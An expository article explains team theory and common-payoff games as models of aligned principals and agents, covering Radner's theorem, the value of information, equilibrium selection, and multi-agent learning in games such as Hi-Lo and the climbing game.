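# Team theory and common-payoff games as models of perfectly aligned principals and agents

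## Shared payoffs, separate information

In economics and game theory, a team is a group of decision makers who share one payoff but have different information and control different actions. In a firm, the usual example, the sales manager knows the orders, the plant manager knows the machines, and both want to raise the firm's profit. Nobody in a team gains by lying or by holding out for a better deal, so if the team does badly, conflicting goals are not the cause. A team is therefore an exact model of a principal (the party whose goals are to be served) and an agent (the party that acts or advises on the principal's behalf) who want the same thing.

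Team theory dates from the mid-1950s. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation, and its study as a first step towards a scientific treatment of organisations in general. The US Office of Naval Research had encouraged this kind of work. Radner and Marschak circulated a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, the same year. A version appeared in a statistics journal in 1962, and later authors cite it as Radner's. Marschak and Radner's book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, followed in 1972.

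According to Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982), Marschak wanted team theory to bring the cost of information into the problem of allocating resources. In earlier models of decentralised planning, all the relevant facts eventually reached the centre, so it hardly mattered who made the decisions. Team theory fixes in advance how much the members can tell each other, and the differences in what they know never go away.

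### The parts of a team

The formal model starts with a set of states of the world, which covers everything uncertain that affects the payoff. Before observing anything, all members hold the same probability distribution *p* over these states, called the common prior. Each member *i* then observes something about the true state ω, written η_i(ω). Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, describes an observation as a cell in a partition of the states. The member learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. The information structure specifies what each member observes before acting.

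Each member also has a set of available actions. A strategy σ_i is a rule that assigns one action to each observation the member might make. Arrow's name for the restriction hidden in that definition is informational feasibility, meaning that a decision cannot depend on more than the decision maker knows. The last part is a single payoff function *u*, which takes everyone's actions and the true state and returns one number for the whole team. The team's problem is to choose all the strategies together, in advance, so as to maximise the expected payoff:

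V(σ) = Σ_ω p(ω) · u(σ_1(η_1(ω)), …, σ_n(η_n(ω)), ω)

If members can talk, a strategy also includes rules for what to look at and what messages to send, as in the model in *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973).

A common-payoff game is any game in which every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. A team is therefore a common-payoff game with an uncertain state and private observations. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) calls this a Bayesian identical-interest game.

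### A bakery with two people

Suppose the owner of a small bakery (the principal) employs a night baker (the agent), and both care only about the day's profit. Each evening the local hotel tells the owner whether it will hold a wedding the next day, which it does on half of all days. The owner then books a pitch for the stall, either in the market or at the hotel. The baker, who works out of town and can't be reached, must bake either a load of bread or a load of cakes without knowing whether there will be a wedding or where the stall will be. A carrier takes the load to the stall. The profits are as follows.

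| Load | Ordinary day, market | Ordinary day, hotel | Wedding day, market | Wedding day, hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Cakes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The two states are equally likely, and only the owner observes which one holds. The baker therefore has two strategies, and the owner has four, one for each way of assigning a pitch to each kind of day. Averaging over the two states gives the expected profit of each of the eight strategy pairs.

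| Owner's strategy | Baker makes bread | Baker makes cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Market every day | 6 | 2 |
| Market on ordinary days, hotel on wedding days | 3 | 7 |
| Hotel on ordinary days, market on wedding days | 3 | 0 |
| Hotel every day | 0 | 5 |

The best entry is 7, where the baker always makes cakes and the owner sells at the hotel on wedding days and in the market on other days. This combination of strategies is team-optimal, meaning that no other combination gives a higher expected shared payoff, given who observes what. If the baker also knew when there was a wedding, the two could sell bread in the market on ordinary days and cakes at the hotel on wedding days, for an average of 8. Because the baker doesn't know, no pair of strategies can reach 8, so 7 is the right standard for judging them.

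### Why the optimum is an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Team theorists call a set of strategies person-by-person optimal if nobody can raise the team's payoff by changing one member's strategy while the others stay fixed. Ui, translating Radner's vocabulary, points out that the two definitions coincide in a team because each player's payoff is the team's payoff.

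Every team-optimal set of strategies σ* is a Nash equilibrium, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If member *i* alone switches from σ*_i to some other strategy, the result is another combination of strategies, and by the definition of σ* its expected payoff is at most V(σ*).
2. V is also member *i*'s own expected payoff, so member *i* does not gain by switching.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this to the 1972 book and call it obvious, but it is still useful. A team that has agreed on its best plan needs no policing, since any member who believes that the others will follow the plan also wants to follow it. It also helps in finding the plan. Arrow considers managers who each know only the supply of their own resource and must split it between joint production and a private use. Holding the other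 managers' rules fixed and solving for one manager, Arrow finds that the best rule is to contribute everything up to some ceiling, so the team only has to search for a few numbers instead of whole functions.

The converse is false, as the bakery example shows. In the top left entry, the baker makes bread and the owner always books the market, for a profit of 6. If the baker alone changes to cakes, profit drops to 2. If the owner alone changes to any other strategy, it drops to 3 or 0. This pair of strategies is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, although both people would prefer 7. Reaching 7 would require both to change at once, and a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one person changing alone. Radner's 1962 theorem rules out such inferior equilibria when the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the actions, subject to technical conditions, but it does not apply here because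 the choice between bread and cakes is discrete.

### What the model removes from agency theory

Economists usually study delegation with agency theory (also called principal-agent theory), in which the agent has its own goals. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, name conflicting objectives and decentralised information as the two basic ingredients. The agent may take actions that the principal cannot see (moral hazard) or know something that the principal does not (adverse selection). Incentive problems require both ingredients. If the agent had different goals but no private information, the principal could control the agent perfectly with a contract, at least if there were a court to enforce it.

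Team theory models decentralised information without conflicting interests. Groves explicitly connects it to principals and agents. If an organisation's payoff function expresses its head's preferences, and the employees share those preferences or behave as if they did, the organisation is a team and has no incentive problem.

Members of a team can receive payoffs of different sizes, as long as those payoffs rank every gamble in the same way. Groves considers a profit-sharing scheme that pays each employee a fixed salary plus some positive fraction of the organisation's payoff. An employee who maximises this pay ranks all strategies exactly as the organisation's head does, so in this model an employee with a one per cent share is as well aligned as one with a fifty per cent share.

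The equivalence fails when members bear private costs. Ui gives the example of a firm whose *n* members each receive an equal share of the value they produce together, v(a)/n, and bear a personal cost c_i(a_i). The members have different goals, but the game has the same equilibria as a team whose single payoff is v(a)/n minus the sum of everyone's costs. The techniques of team theory therefore still work, but this imaginary team maximises the wrong payoff, because it counts only one *n*th of v(a) while the members' joint surplus counts all of it. A group can behave like a team and still put in too little effort, so exact agreement with a principal has to mean agreement on the principal's own payoff.

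LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the same economics to draw the stronger conclusion that conflicting incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. They are not sufficient because, as Laffont and Martimort also point out, when both sides have the same information, a suitable contract can get even a self-interested agent to do what the principal wants. They are not necessary because an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still, through ignorance, do something the principal does not want.

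The bakery example supports the second half. Under the best plan, the baker sends cakes on every ordinary day, which earns 4. The owner knew there was no wedding and would have wanted bread, which earns 6. The baker is entirely loyal but makes the wrong choice half the time. Groves would say this is not an incentive problem, which is correct on that narrower usage, since no bonus or threat could improve on what the baker does. The loss is real on either usage, and the two positions differ mainly in what they call it. LaCroix counts any failure of delegation as a principal-agent problem, while Laffont and Martimort's incentive theory starts only where objectives diverge.

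LaCroix's subject is AI, where the claim is different. A human agent has their own interests, while people program an AI system's objectives and cannot specify them completely and correctly, so LaCroix holds that misaligned objectives can generate the problem. The team model assumes this difficulty away, as do assistance games, in which a human and an AI assistant share the human's payoff although only the human knows its parameters. Because the team model also assumes a single payoff, it does not address LaCroix's further question of whose values the agent should serve when several principals disagree.

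### What a team needs besides agreement

Even with a shared payoff, the owner and the baker need to play the same equilibrium, communicate enough, and hold the same beliefs to reach 7, let alone 8.

Teammates need to coordinate on the same equilibrium even when they avoid bad ones. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if both serve the same group. Either way of splitting up is optimal, but a taxi programmed for one can easily meet a taxi programmed for the other, and then both drive to the same place. If each tosses a fair coin instead, they average 1.5, and neither can do better by changing alone. Finding the best combination of actions is simple given the full payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players, so larger teams may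 never find their optimum.

Communication would raise the bakery's payoff from 7 to 8 a day, so the owner should install a telephone line to the baker if it costs less than 1 a day. Free extra information never hurts a team that chooses its best plan, because members can ignore what they hear. Ui notes that more information can leave people with different goals worse off. In practice, though, team members can seldom share everything. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) assumes that members agree on beliefs and preferences but cannot pool all that they know.

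Agreement on beliefs is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of a team. Radner (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision makers with "common interests and beliefs". Economists sometimes relax the assumption of common beliefs. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) studies teams whose members openly hold different priors about which technology is more productive.

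In the bakery, a difference of this kind can lead the baker to abandon the agreed plan. Suppose the owner thinks that weddings fall on half of all days, while the baker thinks they fall on one day in ten. They have agreed on cakes, with the owner following the weddings. By the baker's reckoning, cakes will earn 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 a day, while bread would earn 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, even though it would go unsold at every wedding. So the baker, who wants only to maximize the owner's profit, makes bread. By the owner's reckoning, this lowers expected profit from 7 to 3 a day.

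## Two managers with one profit and different knowledge

The bakery example had two states and a few discrete choices. When actions can vary continuously, we can use calculus to find the team's best decision rules and derive a formula for the profit lost when the managers don't share what they know.

Take a firm with two branches that share a warehouse. Manager *i* chooses a_i, the amount by which branch *i* raises or cuts its output relative to normal, after observing x_i, the strength of local demand relative to normal. Each x_i has mean 0 and variance 1. The firm's profit, again relative to normal, is

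u = 2x₁a₁ + 2x₂a₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

The terms in x_i raise profit when a branch's output follows its demand, and the squared terms make large changes expensive. The number q, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the branches interact. If q is positive, raising output at both branches overcrowds the warehouse and cutting it at both leaves it half empty, while opposite changes work well together. Either manager could be the principal and the other the agent, since the payoff is symmetric.

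### Solving the team

Suppose manager 1 has seen x₁ and must choose a₁. Only three terms of the profit involve a₁, namely 2x₁a₁ − a₁² − 2q·a₁a₂. Manager 1 does not know a₂ and has to use its expected value given x₁. Setting the derivative with respect to a₁ to zero, and doing the same for manager 2, gives the stationarity conditions:

a₁ = x₁ − q·E[a₂ | x₁]

a₂ = x₂ − q·E[a₁ | x₂]

So each manager follows local demand, corrected for what the other branch is probably doing. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, a manager who sees one learns nothing about the other, and the correction is a constant. The two constants must satisfy m₁ = −q·m₂ and m₂ = −q·m₁, so both are zero and each manager sets a_i = x_i.

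If a manager has different information, the same conditions hold with expectations conditional on what that manager knows. The expected profit at any solution equals E[x₁a₁ + x₂a₂], which follows from multiplying each condition by its own a_i, taking expectations and adding. The results for independent x₁ and x₂ are as follows.

| Who knows what | Manager 1's rule | Manager 2's rule | Expected profit | With q = 0.5 |
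|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither observes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each sees only their own x | x₁ | x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Manager 1 also tells manager 2 | x₁/(1 − q²) | x₂ − q·x₁/(1 − q²) | 1 + 1/(1 − q²) | 2.33 |
| Each tells the other | (x₁ − q·x₂)/(1 − q²) | (x₂ − q·x₁)/(1 − q²) | 2/(1 − q²) | 2.67 |

To see where the difference between 2 and 2.67 comes from, suppose a coin toss at each branch decides whether demand is strong (+1) or weak (−1). When demand is strong at both branches, managers who see only their own x both raise output by 1 and crowd the warehouse, for a profit of 1. If they had talked, each would have raised output by 2/3 and the firm would have earned 1.33. When one branch is strong and the other weak, managers who haven't talked choose +1 and −1, and the firm earns 3. If they had talked, they would have chosen +2 and −2 and the firm would have earned 4, because each would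 have known that the other's change would offset his own. Without talking, they change output too much when demand is the same at both branches and too little when it differs, because a manager who sees only his own x can't tell which situation he is in.

In the one-way case, manager 1 learns nothing new by telling manager 2 about x₁, but should now respond more strongly to local demand, by 1.33·x₁ instead of x₁, because manager 2 will adjust to whatever manager 1 does. Most of the gain in expected profit comes from manager 2's adjustment. If manager 1 kept to the old rule and only manager 2 adapted, expected profit would reach 2.25 instead of 2.33.

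The firm loses the remaining 0.67 because its managers know different things. As in the bakery, only messages can recover this loss, not bonuses or a closer match of goals. Each of the two messages is worth 0.33 here.

### When the two markets move together

Now let x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ. A manager who sees strong local demand can infer something about the other branch. If x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal, or are the coin tosses of the last example with some tendency to match, the best estimate of x_j given x_i is ρx_i. Trying a rule of the form a_i = b·x_i in the stationarity conditions gives b = 1 − qρb, so

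a_i = x_i/(1 + qρ)

Ui derives the same rule for normally distributed signals in a more general setting. The expected profit is 2/(1 + qρ) with separate information and 2(1 − qρ)/(1 − q²) with full sharing. Subtracting one from the other leaves a loss of

2q²(1 − ρ²) / [(1 − q²)(1 + qρ)]

With q = 0.5 the figures are:

| Correlation ρ | Separate information | Full sharing | Loss | Loss as a share of full sharing |
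|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 1.47 | 0.09 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 0% |

Profits are lower further down the table because branches whose demand rises and falls together compete for the warehouse more often, whatever their managers know. The fair comparison is therefore across each row. The loss disappears if q = 0, because the branches don't interact and neither manager needs to know about the other, or if ρ is 1 or −1, because each manager can work out the other's demand exactly. In all other cases a loss remains. Its share of the full-sharing profit is q²(1 − ρ²)/(1 − q²ρ²), which grows as the actions become more interdependent.

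### Radner's theorem

Solving the stationarity conditions shows only that neither manager can gain alone. Always baking bread for the market passed that test too, but here passing it is enough, by Radner's 1962 theorem. The conditions are that

- the team is static, meaning that only chance, and no other member's action, affects what each member observes;
- actions are real numbers (or lists of them), and the payoff is a smooth and strictly concave function of all the actions together;
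- the expected payoff has an upper bound, and certain averages used in the proof are finite.

Any person-by-person optimal set of strategies is then team-optimal, and there is only one such set. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) gives a modern version of this result with a finiteness condition that is easier to check than Radner's. For the core of the proof, let σ* be a set of strategies satisfying the stationarity conditions, and let σ′ be any other set.

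1. A smooth concave function lies below its tangents. In every state, therefore, the payoff from σ′ is at most the payoff from σ* plus the sum, over members, of (∂u/∂a_i)·(σ′_i − σ*_i), with the derivatives taken at σ*.
2. Member *i*'s change of action, σ′_i − σ*_i, depends only on what member *i* observes. Given any such observation, stationarity makes the expected derivative zero. Every term in the sum therefore averages to zero.
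3. Averaging over the states gives V(σ′) ≤ V(σ*). With strict concavity, the inequality is strict unless the two sets of strategies agree.

The second step requires the static condition because it compares σ′ and σ* on the same observations. If one member's action could change what another sees, as in Witsenhausen's problem, the comparison would fail. The second step also requires all members to average with a common prior.

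Profit must be concave in both actions jointly. Suppose that q were 2 instead of 0.5, with independent demands. Profit would still be concave in each manager's own action, and a_i = x_i would still be person-by-person optimal, with an expected profit of 2. Changing one branch's output by 3 would lower expected profit to −7, but if manager 1 added 3 and manager 2 subtracted 3, it would rise to 20. Neither manager could find this improvement by changing only their own output.

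The word "strictly" rules out ties. Suppose q is exactly 1 and both managers see the same x. The profit is then 2x(a₁ + a₂) − (a₁ + a₂)², which depends only on total output, so any split of a total of x between the branches is optimal. If manager 1 follows the optimal plan in which branch 1 makes the whole change, and manager 2 follows the one in which branch 2 does, each chooses x. The total is then 2x and the profit is zero.

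Smoothness matters as well, because the proof uses a tangent, and a function has no single tangent at a kink. In Arrow's resource team, the joint product equals the smallest of the managers' contributions, which is a concave function with a kink. Suppose there are two managers, each with one unit of a resource that would earn 0.3 in private use. If both contribute everything, the team earns 1. If neither contributes anything, it earns 0.6, and a manager who contributed alone would reduce this to 0.3. Contributing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, and so is any other equal contribution, because a manager who gives more than the other wastes the excess.

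The concavity condition is slightly stronger than necessary. Yüksel and Saldi show that the payoff only needs to be concave after averaging over whatever the members' combined observations leave uncertain. In their example, the team minimises a cost instead of maximising a payoff, and the cost is not convex in a tenth of the states. But neither member can tell those states from most of the others, and the average cost is convex.

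Where the conditions hold, there is only one equilibrium, so the managers cannot fail to coordinate by settling on different ones. They can reach it without meeting if each replies in turn to the other's rule. With q and ρ both 0.5, suppose manager 1 starts with the naive rule a₁ = x₁. Manager 2's best reply is 0.75·x₂, manager 1's best reply to that is 0.8125·x₁, then comes 0.797·x₂, and so on towards 0.8, the team-optimal rule. Each reply shrinks the error to a quarter of its previous size.

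The theorem also makes the optimum easier to find. For a quadratic payoff and jointly normal observations, the best rules are linear and can be found by solving a set of linear equations. Without such structure, the problem can be much harder. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general team problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

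### Better information never lowers the optimum

In the independent case, expected profit rose with every step from no information to full sharing. A team's best payoff cannot fall when its members receive additional information, since they can ignore it.

The same reasoning can apply when the old observations are noisy versions of the new ones. Members with the new observations could add the noise themselves by tossing coins, and so reproduce any old plan as a lottery over new ones. A lottery is never better than the best plan in it. Yüksel and Saldi prove that neither private coin tosses nor a shared lottery improves the best payoff of a static team, as long as the randomness is independent of the state and of what the members observe. Better information therefore cannot lower the team's best payoff if the old observations differ from the new only by such noise.

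The proviso is necessary because noise that looks useless to each member can be informative to the pair. For example, two managers earn 1 if they make the same choice in a good year or opposite choices in a bad one, and 0 otherwise. Good and bad years are equally likely, so with no information they can average at most 0.5. Now suppose manager 1 sees a coin toss, and manager 2 sees the same toss in a good year and its reverse in a bad year. Each alone sees a fair coin and learns nothing about the year, but if both act on what they see, they earn 1 every time.

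Two information structures can also be compared when neither contains the other. Suppose both branches face the same demand x, with variance 1, and each manager sees it with an error, also of variance 1. The firm can either give both managers the same report, and so the same error, or have each make an independent estimate. If q = 0.5, expected profit is 0.67 with the shared report and 0.80 with separate estimates, because two managers who make the same mistake strain the warehouse together. If q = −0.5, the branches benefit from moving together, and expected profit is 2 with the shared report and 1.33 with separate estimates. Ui attributes the general rule to the economist Jacques Crémer, who showed in 1990 that a team does better with shared knowledge exactly when its members' actions reinforce each other.

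All this concerns the best payoff, but a team may not be playing its best plan. Suppose the night baker in the earlier example had a telephone and learned about every wedding in advance. It would still be an equilibrium for the baker always to bake bread and the owner always to be in the market. A pair stuck in that equilibrium would earn 6 a day, less than the 7 that a well-coordinated pair could earn without the telephone. Under Radner's conditions a team cannot get stuck this way, because the only equilibrium is the best plan.

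When people's interests conflict, more information can leave them all worse off, even if they play optimally. Suppose two players name the colour of a hidden card, red or black, one after the other, and the second hears the first. If they name the same colour, each gets 4. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 10 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the other colour, and each expects 5. When both have seen it, each names the true colour and gets only 4. Two players who cared about the sum of their winnings would name different colours in either case and collect 10 between them.

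Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify the property that separates the two situations. They consider games in which, under the better information, only one combination of payoffs is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no player could get more without another getting less. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium outcome and that no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. A team with an optimal plan always has this property because its members' payoffs rise and fall together. The uninformed card players lack it because they can divide their winnings in many Pareto-optimal ways. Bassan and colleagues also show that the condition is, in a certain sense, necessary.

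Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, disputes the usual account of how information does harm. The standard examples compare the equilibria of two different games, one in which a player is informed and one in which the player isn't. Neyman argues that the two situations should be parts of one larger game, and shows that a player who alone becomes better informed then cannot be worse off at equilibrium. This result doesn't cover the card game, where both players learn the colour and each knows that the other has. The information does harm them there, because they are rivals.

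### Many enterprises and one scarce resource

A large firm can't have everyone tell everyone everything. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, asked how much of the benefit of full sharing a firm can get from a small amount of communication. Their simplest model has *n* enterprises, and the output of each has the same form as the two managers' profit above. The enterprise's own manager chooses one of the two actions, which might be a production technique. A central resource manager chooses the other, which is the quantity of a scarce resource allotted to the enterprise. The allotments must add up to the available supply. Groves and Radner compared four information structures.

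| Communication | What each enterprise manager knows | What the resource manager knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Own production conditions | The supply |
| One exchange of price and demand | Own conditions and the supply | The supply and every enterprise's demand |
| Complete exchange with the centre | Own conditions and the supply | Everything |
| Complete communication | Everything | Everything |

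The exchange of price and demand imitates a market that stops after one round. The resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the quantity that would maximise its profit at that price. The price can reveal at most the supply, because the resource manager knows nothing else at that point. If the enterprises instead sent their demands first and the resource manager then replied, the reply could pass information from one enterprise to another, and in this model the result would be as good as complete communication.

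Groves and Radner found that one exchange of price and demand does exactly as well as a complete exchange of information with the resource manager. An enterprise's production conditions consist of two numbers, but the resource manager needs only the combination of them that determines how much an extra unit of the resource would be worth there. The enterprise's demand conveys that combination.

They also found that as the number of enterprises grows, the percentage loss relative to complete communication shrinks to zero. Their model, worked out with q = 0.5, equally weighted enterprises and a fixed supply, implies that a single exchange captures 86 per cent of the value of complete communication with two enterprises, 97 per cent with ten and 99.7 per cent with a hundred. An enterprise manager does not know the other enterprises' demands, which affect the enterprise's allotment. With many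 independent enterprises, the average demand becomes predictable, so the manager can forecast the allotment almost exactly without hearing from the others.

These results depend on quadratic production functions, although Groves and Radner mention approximations for other cases. They also depend on treating the organisation as a team. No common price would make the optimal decisions maximise each enterprise's own profit, so managers who cared only about that profit would depart from the plan. Groves and Radner deliberately leave aside how to motivate managers, and suggest picturing each one as a computer that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system.

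In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (1979), Arrow and Radner compared two arrangements for a team that runs many production processes. In one, the resource manager allocates with full information while each process manager decides on local information alone. In the other, everyone decides with full information. If the processes' random conditions are independent and identically distributed, and some regularity assumptions hold, giving the process managers full information adds almost nothing to expected output per process in a large team.

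The loss per enterprise can vanish even when the total loss does not. In the example with q = 0.5, if the random numbers in the enterprises' production conditions have variance 1, the total loss rises with the number of enterprises, towards a ceiling of about 0.56. It becomes negligible only relative to the gains from communication, which grow without limit. The averaging also requires the random numbers to be independent. If a common shock moved every enterprise's demand at once, a manager could no longer predict the average, and the loss per enterprise might not disappear. A principal with a single agent has nobody else to average over, which is why the two branch managers lose a quarter of their potential profit when they cannot talk, even though they agree completely.

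## Two players who agree and still settle for the worse outcome

When Radner's conditions fail, a team can have several equilibria, and the members' agreement about payoffs does not determine which one they will play. The simplest example is Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ.

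Both choosing Hi is an equilibrium. Both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3. Hi then earns 2 × 1/3 and Lo earns 1 × 2/3, so neither player can gain by changing, and the average payoff is 2/3. The equilibria worth 1 and 2/3 are Pareto-dominated, meaning that another outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. In a team, every equilibrium below the optimum is Pareto-dominated.

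Most people see at once that they should choose Hi, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the usual assumptions of game theory. A rational player chooses the best reply to what the other will probably do. In Hi-Lo, that means Hi if the other's chance of choosing Hi is above 1/3, and Lo if it is below. To estimate that chance, the player has to think through the decision of another rational player who faces the same problem. Each should choose Hi if they expect the other to choose Hi, and Lo if they expect Lo, so the reasoning is circular and never establishes that they should choose Hi.

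### The climbing game

People rarely fail at Hi-Lo, but many programs that learn by trial and error fail at the climbing game, a team game that Claus and Boutilier (1998) devised in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
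| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two learners play this game repeatedly. Each tries its actions at random to begin with, keeps a running estimate of what each one earns, and gradually shifts towards the best. Against a partner who chooses at random, the average payoffs are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
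| Column player | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Both learners therefore turn to their third action and get 5. Because the column player now nearly always picks column 3, the row player discovers that row 2 yields 6. After the row player moves there, the column player discovers that column 2 yields 7. They then stop, because any change by one player alone makes the outcome worse. To reach 11, both would have to change at once, and if only one did, they would get −30.

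The simulated learners in Claus and Boutilier's paper followed this path. The paper also states a theorem, with an informal proof, that such learners settle on an equilibrium with near certainty, though not necessarily the best one, if they keep trying every action but explore less and less.

Claus and Boutilier compared learners that ignore their partner with learners that watch the partner's actions and estimate the whole payoff table. The second kind did only slightly better in a simple coordination game. Such a learner can fail to choose the best outcome even when it is in its table, because it picks the best reply to what its partner has mostly done so far.

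The third actions keep the learners from reaching the equilibrium worth 11, even though neither action is part of that equilibrium or the one worth 7. Without them, each player's first action would average −9.5 against a random partner and the second −11.5, so both learners would go straight to the equilibrium worth 11.

### Climbing in small steps

Many learning programs adjust their strategy in small steps that raise the payoff, and designers often train several copies of a program with the same settings. Emmons and colleagues worked out what this procedure guarantees in a symmetric team, where swapping the players leaves the payoff unchanged. Hi-Lo is symmetric, but the climbing game is not, because row 2 with column 3 pays 6 while row 3 with column 2 pays 0.

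Suppose all the players use the same strategy, possibly a randomised one, and they can't raise the payoff by all making the same small change to it. Emmons and colleagues prove that this local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, even by a large change.

1. Suppose, to the contrary, that one of the *n* players could gain an amount *g* on average by switching to some action while the others stayed put.
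2. Let every player shift a tiny probability ε towards that action. The chance that exactly one player acts differently is about *n*ε, which adds about *n*ε*g* to the expected payoff.
3. The chance that two or more players act differently is of the order of ε², so whatever harm they do is negligible if ε is small enough. The payoff therefore rises, and the starting point was not a local optimum.

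In Hi-Lo, if both players choose Hi with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

2p² + (1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p + 1

This function has local optima at p = 1, worth 2, and at p = 0, worth 1. A program that climbs from a starting point above 1/3 ends at Hi, and from below 1/3 it ends at Lo. The guarantee therefore covers the worse outcome as well as the better one. The equilibrium at p = 1/3 is the lowest point on the curve, so an equilibrium need not be a local optimum.

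The theorem implies that once the copies have reached a local optimum, improving the result requires retraining at least two of them.

Players can also improve on a local optimum by changing their strategies in different ways, as the two taxis that toss fair coins can. If one favours the passengers going home even slightly, the other does best by always serving those going to work. The first should then always serve those going home, which raises the payoff from 1.5 to 2. Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from some degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum withstands small joint changes of this kind only if no player randomises. They also generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, a hundred of each size. When the payoffs were random, the best symmetric strategy they found involved randomising in 36 to 60 per cent of the games, depending on the size.

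In the same experiments, a single run of a learning algorithm found the best known solution up to 93 per cent of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24 per cent in harder ones. With ten runs from different starting points, at least one found it in 87 per cent of cases or more.

### Optimistic learners

Researchers in multi-agent learning call the problem in the climbing game relative overgeneralisation. A learner averages over its partner's possible actions, so an action looks bad if it is excellent when the partner chooses the right action but terrible when the partner chooses the wrong one. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the gap between a bad equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large.

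Better data may not help. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) presents a method for making the learners' experience more representative of their current strategies, but notes that even with perfect sampling, learners will reach the worse equilibrium if the average direction of improvement leads there.

The usual remedy is to make learners optimistic. In the climbing game, a row player who judges each row by its best cell sees 11, 7 and 5, and a column player who does the same sees 11, 7 and 6. Both choose their first action and get 11. In milder versions, learners raise their estimates faster than they lower them, or ignore some of the worst results early in training. Garrido-Merchán regards all of these as ways to choose between equilibria. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents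 moved around a small grid where the best meeting place carried a penalty of 10 if one of them strayed. Ordinary learners concentrated on a safer, inferior spot, and optimistic updates moved them towards the better one.

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build the same assumption into a modern algorithm. During training, their program scores each action as if the partner will respond with the action that gives the program the highest payoff, which is sensible in a team because both players receive the same payoff. The program reached a payoff of 11 in the climbing game, while two widely used algorithms, MAPPO and MAA2C, reached lower payoffs.

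Optimism can fail when there are two best outcomes. Claus and Boutilier's other example, the penalty game, has two combinations worth 10 and a safe one worth 2, but the players receive a penalty if each aims for a different 10. Christianos and colleagues set the penalty at 100 and tested Friends-QL, an older algorithm that also assumes a helpful partner. Its agents sometimes agreed on a 10 and sometimes received −100. Claus and Boutilier had seen purely optimistic learners fail in the same way in 1998, but learners that weighted their optimism by how likely the partner was to match reached 10 every time. Partners who train separately face a harder version of this problem, as in the card game Hanabi, discussed below.

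Christianos and colleagues' own program reached 10 in the penalty game, but it has to consider every combination of actions. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million combinations in every situation. A version that considers agents in pairs needs less computation, and it reached 11 in the two-player climbing game but not in a three-player one.

Researchers still use the climbing game as a test. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) included it, and so does *QSIM* (2026), which describes many algorithms as still getting stuck at safer equilibria. Designers can now solve the game by training all the agents together, but only if they know that the agents share a payoff and build that into the training.

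Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, instead represent each player's strategy as readable code. The two sides take turns, with a language model reading the partner's code and rewriting its own player's code as a best response. They report that this solves several standard coordination games. Unlike a fixed action, code can contain conditions such as "choose row 1 if the partner's program would then choose column 1". However, the bad equilibria remain. If one program chooses column 2 whatever it reads, its partner's best response is still to choose row 2.

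### Is choosing the best equilibrium a rule of reason?

Human players, unlike the simulated learners, can reason about the payoff table. The simplest proposal is a principle of rationality under which players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the alternatives. Game theorists call this payoff dominance, and John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made it part of their theory of equilibrium selection in 1988. It gives the right answer in Hi-Lo and the climbing game.

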